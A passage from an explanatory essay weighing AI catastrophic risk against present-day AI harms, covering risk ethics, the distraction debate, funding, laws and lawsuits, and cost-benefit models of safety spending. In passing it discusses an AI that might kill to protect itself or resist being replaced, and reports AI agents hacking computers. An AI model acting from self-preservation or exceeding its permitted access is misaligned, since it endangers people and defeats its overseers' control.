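All three cases carry one expected death, so minimizing expected harm means sacrificing Bob's leg in each. Contractualists who judge by prospects would let Bob keep his leg, because each Californian has only a trivial complaint, about as serious as the risk of crossing a road. Those who judge by outcomes say that somebody will certainly die in the first two cases, and they count that person's complaint in full. Otsuka would save the Californian in both, but Steuwer would do so only in Dust, where the victim is already a particular person, though nobody has identified them.

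Johann Frick's 2015 article *Contractualism and Social Risk* defends judging by each person's prospects. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. About a thousand children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but Frick thinks it is permissible to use it, because it offers each child, considered alone, the better prospect.

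Extinction still matters when we judge by each person's prospects, because everyone alive would be a victim. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% over 20 years, each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being killed, which is 40,000 times the risk to one of Otsuka's Californians. The highest estimate of present-day harm, spread evenly across everyone, comes to a risk of about 1 in 8,500 per person over the same period.

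But present-day harm is very unevenly shared. The high guess for military targeting was 20,000 extra deaths a year. If they all occurred among Gaza's roughly 2 million people, each resident would face a 1% risk of death in a single year, ten times the risk of dying in an extinction over 20 years. On Frick's view, those residents would have the stronger complaint, even though extinction has the larger expected death toll. Doctors face a similar conflict. If 10 million people each have a 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal disease and another 10,000 each have a 1-in-100 risk, the first group will suffer ten times as many deaths, but each person in the second faces 100 times the risk. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that judging by prospects captures many people's intuitions about such cases, though perhaps not all of them.

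Judging by outcomes favours present-day victims even more. AI will almost certainly help to ruin or kill somebody this year, whereas an AI catastrophe will probably never kill anyone. Steuwer suggests that people who judge by outcomes should discount each complaint by the chance that nobody suffers the harm. With a 0.1% risk of extinction, each of 8 billion people then has a complaint worth a thousandth of a death. Compared one at a time, each of these complaints is weaker than that of one person who is certain to die. A government would therefore have to save that person rather than remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that everybody dies, which is even harder to accept than tossing a coin for the swimmers.

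The relevance view probably avoids this result. Voorhoeve sets risk aside, but the same test can be tried on risk by asking whether someone could decently refuse to run a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to save a stranger. Most people would say yes. They admire living kidney donors, whose risk of dying is lower than that, without thinking that everybody must donate. The 8 billion claims would then count, and together they would easily outweigh one death. With a one-in-a-million risk, the refusal looks selfish, so the claims might not count, however many there were.

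None of these theories has replaced the cost-benefit calculation. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge by outcomes, they struggle to justify the risks in most public policy, since almost any road or vaccine will kill someone. If they judge by prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

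### What people owe for harm they cause

The Dutch government owed compensation to the parents it had falsely accused, and it could not have justified withholding the money on the grounds that pandemic research would save more lives. Likewise, a police force that jails the wrong person owes that person redress. This is the most secure part of the ethicists' case, since it holds even if the total harm is small and the probability of catastrophe is high.

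What victims can claim is less clear when a risky practice benefits nearly everyone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging the practice by people's prospects can't explain why its victims should receive reasonable compensation. If driverless cars make everybody safer, everybody had reason to accept them, including a pedestrian who is later hit by one. The pedestrian still seems to deserve compensation, which is a reason to doubt that only prospects matter.

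Companies that build dangerous AI also have duties to the people they put at risk. Nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction, so the only way to meet those duties is to take precautions. A company owes these precautions in addition to compensation for people its products have already hurt, so spending on one doesn't excuse neglecting the other.

The duty to repair a harm falls on the people and institutions responsible for it. A foundation that has harmed nobody, or a student choosing a career, has no such duty and may reasonably work on whatever would prevent the most harm. A tax office that has wrongly impoverished thousands of families must repay what it owes them, even if the money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

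## Does concern about catastrophe take attention and resources from present-day harms?

A government can compensate the victims of a faulty program and also pay for precautions against disaster if it has enough money, staff and parliamentary time for both. According to the distraction argument, talk of catastrophe leaves less of all three for addressing the harm AI already does. To support this argument, someone would have to identify something that work on present-day harms has lost and show that talk of catastrophe caused the loss. The cause is harder to establish, because a law against discrimination, for example, can fail for many reasons unrelated to concern about catastrophe.

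### Four alleged effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pieced the argument together from interviews, blog posts and the 2023 *Nature* editorial. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate debates about policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
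- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their bills at future AI.

The argument also needs the premise that these effects distract people from dealing with the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find the whole argument "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the verdict is not quite neutral.

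On investment, they reply that ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, and they see no evidence that fear of extinction drove it. That is plausible for 2023, but worry about catastrophe did help to build the industry in earlier years. The founders of OpenAI in 2015 and of Anthropic in 2021 gave the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for starting, and Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing funder of work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round. This history is stronger evidence for Marcus's complaint that doom talk enriches AI companies than for the distraction argument, because a richer industry can increase both present-day harms and the risk of catastrophe without anyone's attention moving from one to the other.

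Industry leaders also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, by playing down the risks. Their influence comes from money and power, which they would have without any talk of extinction. AI companies also do not consistently steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and inaccurate pictures from its image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep its staff from warning regulators about risks, which a company seeking publicity for those risks would be unlikely to do.

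As an example of how politicians have acted, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of his objections was that the vetoed bill ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

They also doubt that distraction follows from these effects, because attention is not a fixed quantity. Someone alarmed by one danger of AI may start to look harder at the others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a researcher worried about bias might spend a budget on removing biased and abusive text from training data, which on some accounts of existential risk would do nothing to reduce that risk.

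Much of this reply is that the critics have not proved their case. That doesn't prove them wrong, and examples from California in 2024 can't show what happened elsewhere or later.

### What readers of alarming headlines think

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophe distracts the public from present-day harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of each article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five headlines about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

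Reading headlines that warned of catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings among the people who read these headlines. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the large number of comparisons.

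| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Study 2 found a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The critics would predict this, since a biased hiring program seems minor compared with a global catastrophe. But the fall did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so any such contrast effect is probably slight.

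These experiments measure opinion well, but opinion is only part of the argument. A participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through years of coverage, and no participant had to allocate a budget or draft a bill.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 test that made people choose, though only between messages. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 Americans saw four messages from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked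 it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want laws to reduce it. They advise people who share that aim to talk about jobs and children, arguing that voters who care about those will demand regulation that also reduces the larger risks. They note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit in 2023, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting on suicides connected with chatbots.

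The method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people, and choosing a message in a survey takes much less commitment than writing to a member of Congress. The test also predates the arguments and incidents of 2026, which may have changed what people find compelling. Still, the least compelling message seems unlikely to draw the public's attention away from the most compelling ones. If warnings of extinction distract anyone, they most likely distract ministers, officials and donors, who heard them directly from famous scientists and chief executives.

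Arvind Narayanan, who argued in 2023 that other AI risks were more urgent than extinction, no longer thinks that concern about extinction distracts from them. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered the public and the advocacy groups that influence policy separately, and thought that neither had been distracted. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's work since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

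### Money and researchers

Warnings of extinction first became front-page news in the spring of 2023, and work on present-day harms did not visibly suffer that year. Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and the best-known critics mostly held steady or rose. Critics such as Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers as fast as before, if not faster. Higher search interest in existential risk was associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and slightly less in copyright. Most of the other relationships were too weak to distinguish from zero. But interest in AI as a whole was growing fast after ChatGPT, so interest in AI ethics could have grown even if concern about catastrophe drew some attention away from it.

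Grants are better evidence, because foundations have to choose where their money goes. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, which is nearly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so Ford may have made these decisions before the warnings, but that doesn't explain the later pledges. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. In October 2025, a coalition that included the MacArthur and Ford foundations promised $500 million over five years through a programme called Humanity AI.

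Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, spent roughly $50 million on it in 2023. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about twice that, although it also covers education and culture, and funding for safety has grown since 2023. The two sums come mostly from different people, which matters more for the distraction argument. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and it also funded work on malaria and the treatment of farm animals. If it hadn't spent the money on AI risk, it would probably have spent it on those causes rather than on audits of hiring software.

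Inside AI companies, work on present-day harms and work on catastrophe draw on the same budget, and both have been cut. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was hurrying OpenAI's models into its products. OpenAI broke up its team for controlling superintelligent AI in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The cause in both cases was probably the race to release products, which leaves fewer resources for anything that slows a release, rather than competition between the two kinds of work.

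Researchers' time is scarce too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed, so neither field has driven the other out of the main conferences. However, the safety papers aren't all about catastrophe, because the category includes research on making ordinary systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which would help hospitals as well as help prevent disasters.

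The two camps seldom write together, and about 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the split stems partly from the distraction argument and partly from engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller also report that the few links between the camps depend on a small number of people, since 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors connecting them run through the best-connected 1% of authors.

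That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, although a single keyword from each field was enough to make a paper mixed. The data also cover only co-authorship, and people in one camp may read and cite the other's work without writing papers together.

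If few people would move between AI safety and AI fairness, a new post in safety takes few researchers away from fairness, which weakens the distraction argument. Students who haven't yet chosen a field are an exception, and nobody seems to have measured what they would have done without the safety posts.

### Which laws have been weakened, and why

Present-day harms and catastrophic risks are most likely to compete for attention in lawmaking and regulation, because parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff. In October 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order that addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous new models. Swoboda and colleagues count it as evidence that politicians can attend to both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. Donald Trump revoked the entire order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

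The record looks worse in Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk were on catastrophic dangers and one was on democracy, fairness and civil rights. The organisers wrote that they didn't mean to play down bias or job losses, which they thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues accept this reasoning and compare the event to climate summits that put global warming ahead of habitat loss.

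This division of labour is reasonable only if somebody does the rest of the work. Two months before the summit, the same government had quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When it launched the AI Safety Institute, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, Parliament loosened the restrictions on computers making important decisions about people without human involvement.

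The institute is probably the clearest case of real substitution, because a single organisation with a single budget gave up work on bias to concentrate on other subjects. But those subjects were not all catastrophic. It kept fraud and images of child sexual abuse alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute also dropped "safety" from its name, and the timing suggests American influence. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, had said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In March 2025 the American standards agency removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners. A British government that wanted good relations with the United States, and investment from its technology companies, had reasons to avoid both terms. Concern about catastrophe may still have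 helped ministers decide what to cut, since focusing the institute on the gravest dangers gave them an easy excuse to leave out bias.

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. The rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses like these. It did not propose the same delay for the main duties on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties, which include assessing the risk of losing control of a model, had applied since August 2025.

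The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules weren't ready, and it was also trying to make European business more competitive. Dozens of large European companies had asked that July for a two-year pause to both sets of rules, and on the high-risk rules the Commission largely took their side. The result resembles the trade the critics describe, but the companies wanted fewer obligations of both kinds, not protection from extinction instead of discrimination.

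The critics have a better example in the code of practice, which sets out how makers of those powerful models can comply. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies should assess, alongside weapons and loss of control. In the final version, from July 2025, discrimination is no longer among the risks that every such company must assess. The four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters could answer that the rules on high-risk uses already cover discrimination in hiring and credit, but the Commission then proposed to delay those rules.

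Colorado retreated further. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. The state postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies will still have to keep records and tell people about automated tools that materially influence important decisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. These duties begin in January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays them.

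The people who fought the original law left a clear record of their reasons:

- Technology companies said that its costs would lead firms to avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, which traces the new law to several years of negotiation.
- Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 on free-speech grounds. It argued that the law forced developers to build the state's preferred views into their systems, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reported.
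- The US Justice Department (2026) asked to join xAI's suit. It argued that the law itself violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and its officials complained of "woke DEI ideology" and of barriers to winning the AI race.

Even the weaker law has met resistance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. None of these objections relates to catastrophe.

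Musk is the hardest case for anyone who dismisses the distraction argument. He has warned that AI could cause "civilization destruction", signed the 2023 pause letter and supported the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, yet his company xAI challenged a law on discrimination in court. Someone can evidently fear catastrophe and still oppose protection from present-day harm. But xAI didn't use that fear as an argument, and a company unconcerned about extinction could have filed the same complaint.

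While Colorado retreated from its original law, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's replacement law, according to AI Law Tracker. The California and New York laws require the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. California's law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below those most researchers use.

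Lawmakers in California and New York took no time away from lawmakers in Colorado, so the contrast between these states is not a case of one concern taking attention from the other. Illinois's law against discriminatory AI in employment took effect on the same day as California's law on advanced models. Colorado passed a chatbot safety law in the same year that it weakened its rules on discrimination. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, and hardly any were about catastrophe.

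A bill's fate seems to depend on how much it demands, and of how many companies. The Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made developers liable for catastrophes, while the one he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. Colorado likewise dropped a duty to prevent discrimination but kept duties to disclose. Laws on advanced models also affect only a handful of developers, whereas Colorado's original law would have reached many employers, banks and landlords, each with a reason to object. Industry pressure explains the outcomes in both states, but the distraction argument doesn't explain why the stronger bill on catastrophe failed too.

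### Campaigners who work on both

The two camps have a reason to cooperate because they share opponents. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked rules on discrimination, chatbots and catastrophic risk alike. Child-safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general and people worried about extinction objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

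On November 12, 2026, a more ambitious alliance of four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A year earlier, one of the four, the consumer group Public Citizen, was urging the US government to stop using Musk's chatbot Grok because of errors and bias, drafting a model law to protect children from manipulative chatbots, and tracking state bills on AI in health-insurance decisions. The other three are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

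A lawsuit by nonprofits against AI companies covers both harm that has already happened and harm that may never happen. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. They include developing superintelligence, letting AI improve itself, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers, which AI agents did several times in 2026. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

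Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the executives' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The lawsuit is a fair example of what Swoboda and colleagues meant when they argued earlier that companies would be foolish to use such warnings to escape regulation, because frightened people tend to ask for more of it.

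Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others of hypocrisy for warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Hanna and Bender made a similar criticism in 2023, but Public Citizen, unlike them, believes the warnings and wants the companies to act on them.

Concern about present-day harms can also support efforts to prevent catastrophe. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted, and it blames the company's haste to win "the AI arms race". In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which many people worried about catastrophe would welcome. After that request,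 OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place, according to Bot Mutiny. The judge has not yet decided, and the company may have had other reasons to pause.

The plaintiffs in the San Francisco suit make a version of the distraction complaint, but they blame the companies rather than the people who raised the alarm. Swenson reports that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advancing AI. This may well be true, but they also have a legal reason to say it, since California's unfair-competition law allows private groups to sue only if they have lost money or property.

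## Where would extra effort prevent the most harm, and can it reduce both kinds?

The next dollar should go where it would prevent the most harm, which may not be the larger problem. The superforecasters' estimate implies about 400,000 expected deaths a year from an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years. Suppose that fraud does as much harm as 1,000 deaths a year, that $10 million of safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe by one part in 100,000, and that $10 million of warnings to bank customers would prevent 1% of the fraud. The research would then prevent 4 expected deaths a year and the warnings would prevent the equivalent of 10, so the money should go to the warnings, even though the expected harm from catastrophe is 400 times larger.

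If a second round of warnings would prevent only 0.3% of the fraud, or 3 death-equivalents, the research becomes the better choice for the next $10 million. Returns often fall steeply like this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proved in 2002 for computer security. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on prevention, however large that loss is, and it should often spend far less.

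### How much would people pay to reduce the risk?

The most detailed attempt to answer this for AI is the economic model by Charles Jones that Leigh's lecture described. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. In the model, people give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. They should go on spending until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk that is worth exactly a dollar to them. If s is the share of income they spend, this means

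s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones puts rough numbers on each factor:

- Effectiveness is 0.01. If everyone spends 1% more on precautions, the probability of extinction falls by 0.01% of itself, for example from 1% to 0.9999%.
- Risk is 1% over the next two decades.
- Value of life is 180, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

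Multiplying them gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it increases. Under the baseline assumptions, half of a 1% risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable risk. If future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Including one future generation the same size as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

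The best amount to spend can also be zero, as it was in a third of the 10 million simulations Jones ran with different assumptions. This happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either making spending five times less effective or lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% would bring the best amount to zero. The superforecasters' estimate implies a risk of about 0.1% over 20 years, so someone who accepts that estimate and Jones's other assumptions should believe both that AI catastrophe has a larger expected harm than present-day AI and that spending money to reduce the risk of catastrophe isn't worthwhile.

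Everything therefore depends on effectiveness, which Jones assumes rather than measures. The 0.01 is a figure that "seems plausible".

The largest percentages also conflict with Jones's own estimate of the benefit. Removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP to people. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the reduction is worth to them. The model seems to include ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. With all ten years of costs included, baseline spending would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeded roughly 2.4%. The simple formula would give about 0.2% of GDP a year instead of 1.8%.

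Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected formula still supports that. It gives 0.2% of American GDP, which is more than $50 billion a year and about a thousand times what Open Philanthropy spent on catastrophic AI risk in 2023. But the corrected full model supports it only if we assume that the risk is several per cent, or that precautions work better than Jones assumed.

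Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls the core takeaway of Jones's model seemingly "incontrovertible" but points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. This matters because a country that paid for precautions would bear the whole cost while every other country shared the benefit. Chevalier also calculates that society's spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $750,000 per life. With that value in place of $10 million, even Jones's uncorrected baseline gives optimal spending of zero.

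Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* what the money would buy. The answer was clear in the pandemic, when people reduced the risk by staying at home. Most proposals for reducing the risk from AI would also affect how companies develop it, so any benefits they delay must be counted against them. In some models, it is still better to forgo those benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that if the risk of extinction could not be eliminated, a planner acting for all of humanity would often choose not to build AI that can do every human job.

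The economist Joshua Gans, who reported Chevalier's asteroid figure, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from a superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically, and that people won't do this because AI is worth too much to them. He also doubts the danger itself, because people who value AI that much have no reason to threaten it, and an AI that nobody threatens has no need to kill people in self-defence. Gans thinks malicious people will be able to do harm with AI well before an AI might kill in self-defence, and he wants more attention on them.

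This argument covers only an AI that kills to protect itself. An AI might also kill because it competes with people for energy, or because someone who wants mass death orders it to. Even if people value AI in general, companies regularly replace their models, so a model that wanted to survive would still be under threat. Gans's alternative also doesn't support working on bias or job loss, because malicious use could itself cause a catastrophe.

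### What a dollar buys on each side

Shulman and Thornley consider a $400 billion programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on making AI do what people intend. They assume it would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, but they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that estimate, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits to Americans are more than 20 times the cost.

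AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme. Cutting the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points has an estimated value of $646 billion, so the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about 1 in 65,000. Nobody has shown that AI safety work achieves even this small reduction. In the forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a commenter notes that a summary of Jones's paper leaves out how much each dollar reduces the risk, although the model has to assume something about it. The commenter adds that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. If some of the accusers are right, part of the money does harm. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic by people who feared AI may be an example.

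Australia's anti-scam programme provides some evidence of how much present-day harm extra effort can prevent. The government gave the National Anti-Scam Centre A$58 million for the three years from July 2023. Reported losses from all scams, whether or not they used AI, fell from about A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. Banks and telephone companies were tightening their own checks during the same period, so the fall can't all be credited to the centre. But if the centre caused even a tenth of it, it prevented more than five dollars of losses in 2024 for each dollar it spent that year.

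Whether the scam centre is better value than Shulman and Thornley's programme depends on whose lives count. At $10 million per life and without discounting, the programme's 181,500 expected American lives are worth about $4.50 for each dollar spent, slightly less than the scam centre achieves. Counting all 5 million expected lives worldwide raises the figure to $125, while the scam centre would achieve only about $55 even if it had caused the entire fall in losses. An American agency that answers only to Americans might reasonably choose fraud prevention. A foundation that cares about everyone should choose the catastrophe programme if it accepts the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a guess, whereas the Australian losses are on record.

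Some bias takes little effort to remove. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed bias in a health-care program that used past spending as a proxy for need. In 2019 they calculated that correcting it would raise the share of black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to make the program predict health as well as cost, its bias fell by 84%. This took little more than a few researchers' time, though similar gains will get harder to find once people have fixed the obvious cases.

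Job loss is harder to fix. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reported in 2022 that training programmes aimed at particular industries raised people's earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. Some of these programmes prepared people for jobs in computer support, much of which AI can now do, so those gains may not hold today.

### Could ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

If present-day harms make a catastrophe more likely, money spent on reducing them does more good than these comparisons suggest. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could end or cripple civilisation. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely powerful system causes a sudden disaster. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years, until a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares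 this to climate change, where no single emission does noticeable damage.

Her main example takes place in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on what is true, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers can get into larger networks through poorly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

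If today's harms together raised the 20-year chance of extinction by just 0.012 percentage points, the extra expected deaths would equal the top estimate of the harm they do directly. But this argument favours work on cybersecurity and public trust much more than work on present-day harm in general. In this scenario, poor digital security makes the blackout possible and distrust prevents a recovery, while a biased hiring program contributes only to the extent that it adds to that distrust.

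The weakest step is the last one, from collapse to permanent collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a financial crash, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself imply extinction, because people live in many places and some can adapt. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. This explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic disrupted almost every country, and most of their economies recovered within a few years.

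She accepts that researchers still need ways to tell when accumulated damage is approaching a dangerous level, and to estimate the probability of a collapse. Until then, any figure for accumulative risk in an expected-harm calculation will be a guess.

In a related argument, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might permanently lose their influence without a final shock or an AI rebellion. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power even where they can't vote. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, that power would shrink. A government could then neglect its citizens, as some governments funded by oil already do. Losses in one area would make losses in others more likely, because whoever controls the economy can influence laws and culture.

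Chin describes one version of this process, in which useful AI causes mass unemployment and leaves people unable to afford to live. Since no single system is at fault, most remedies have to involve managing how AI enters the economy and meeting people's basic needs. Someone who cared only about job loss would recommend much the same measures.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit's group, describes only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

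The objection makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but history is not entirely reassuring, since the machine-breakers lost. Strikes also work only if employers need the strikers. In the gradual account AI would remove that need, so resistance is more likely to work early, before that happens.

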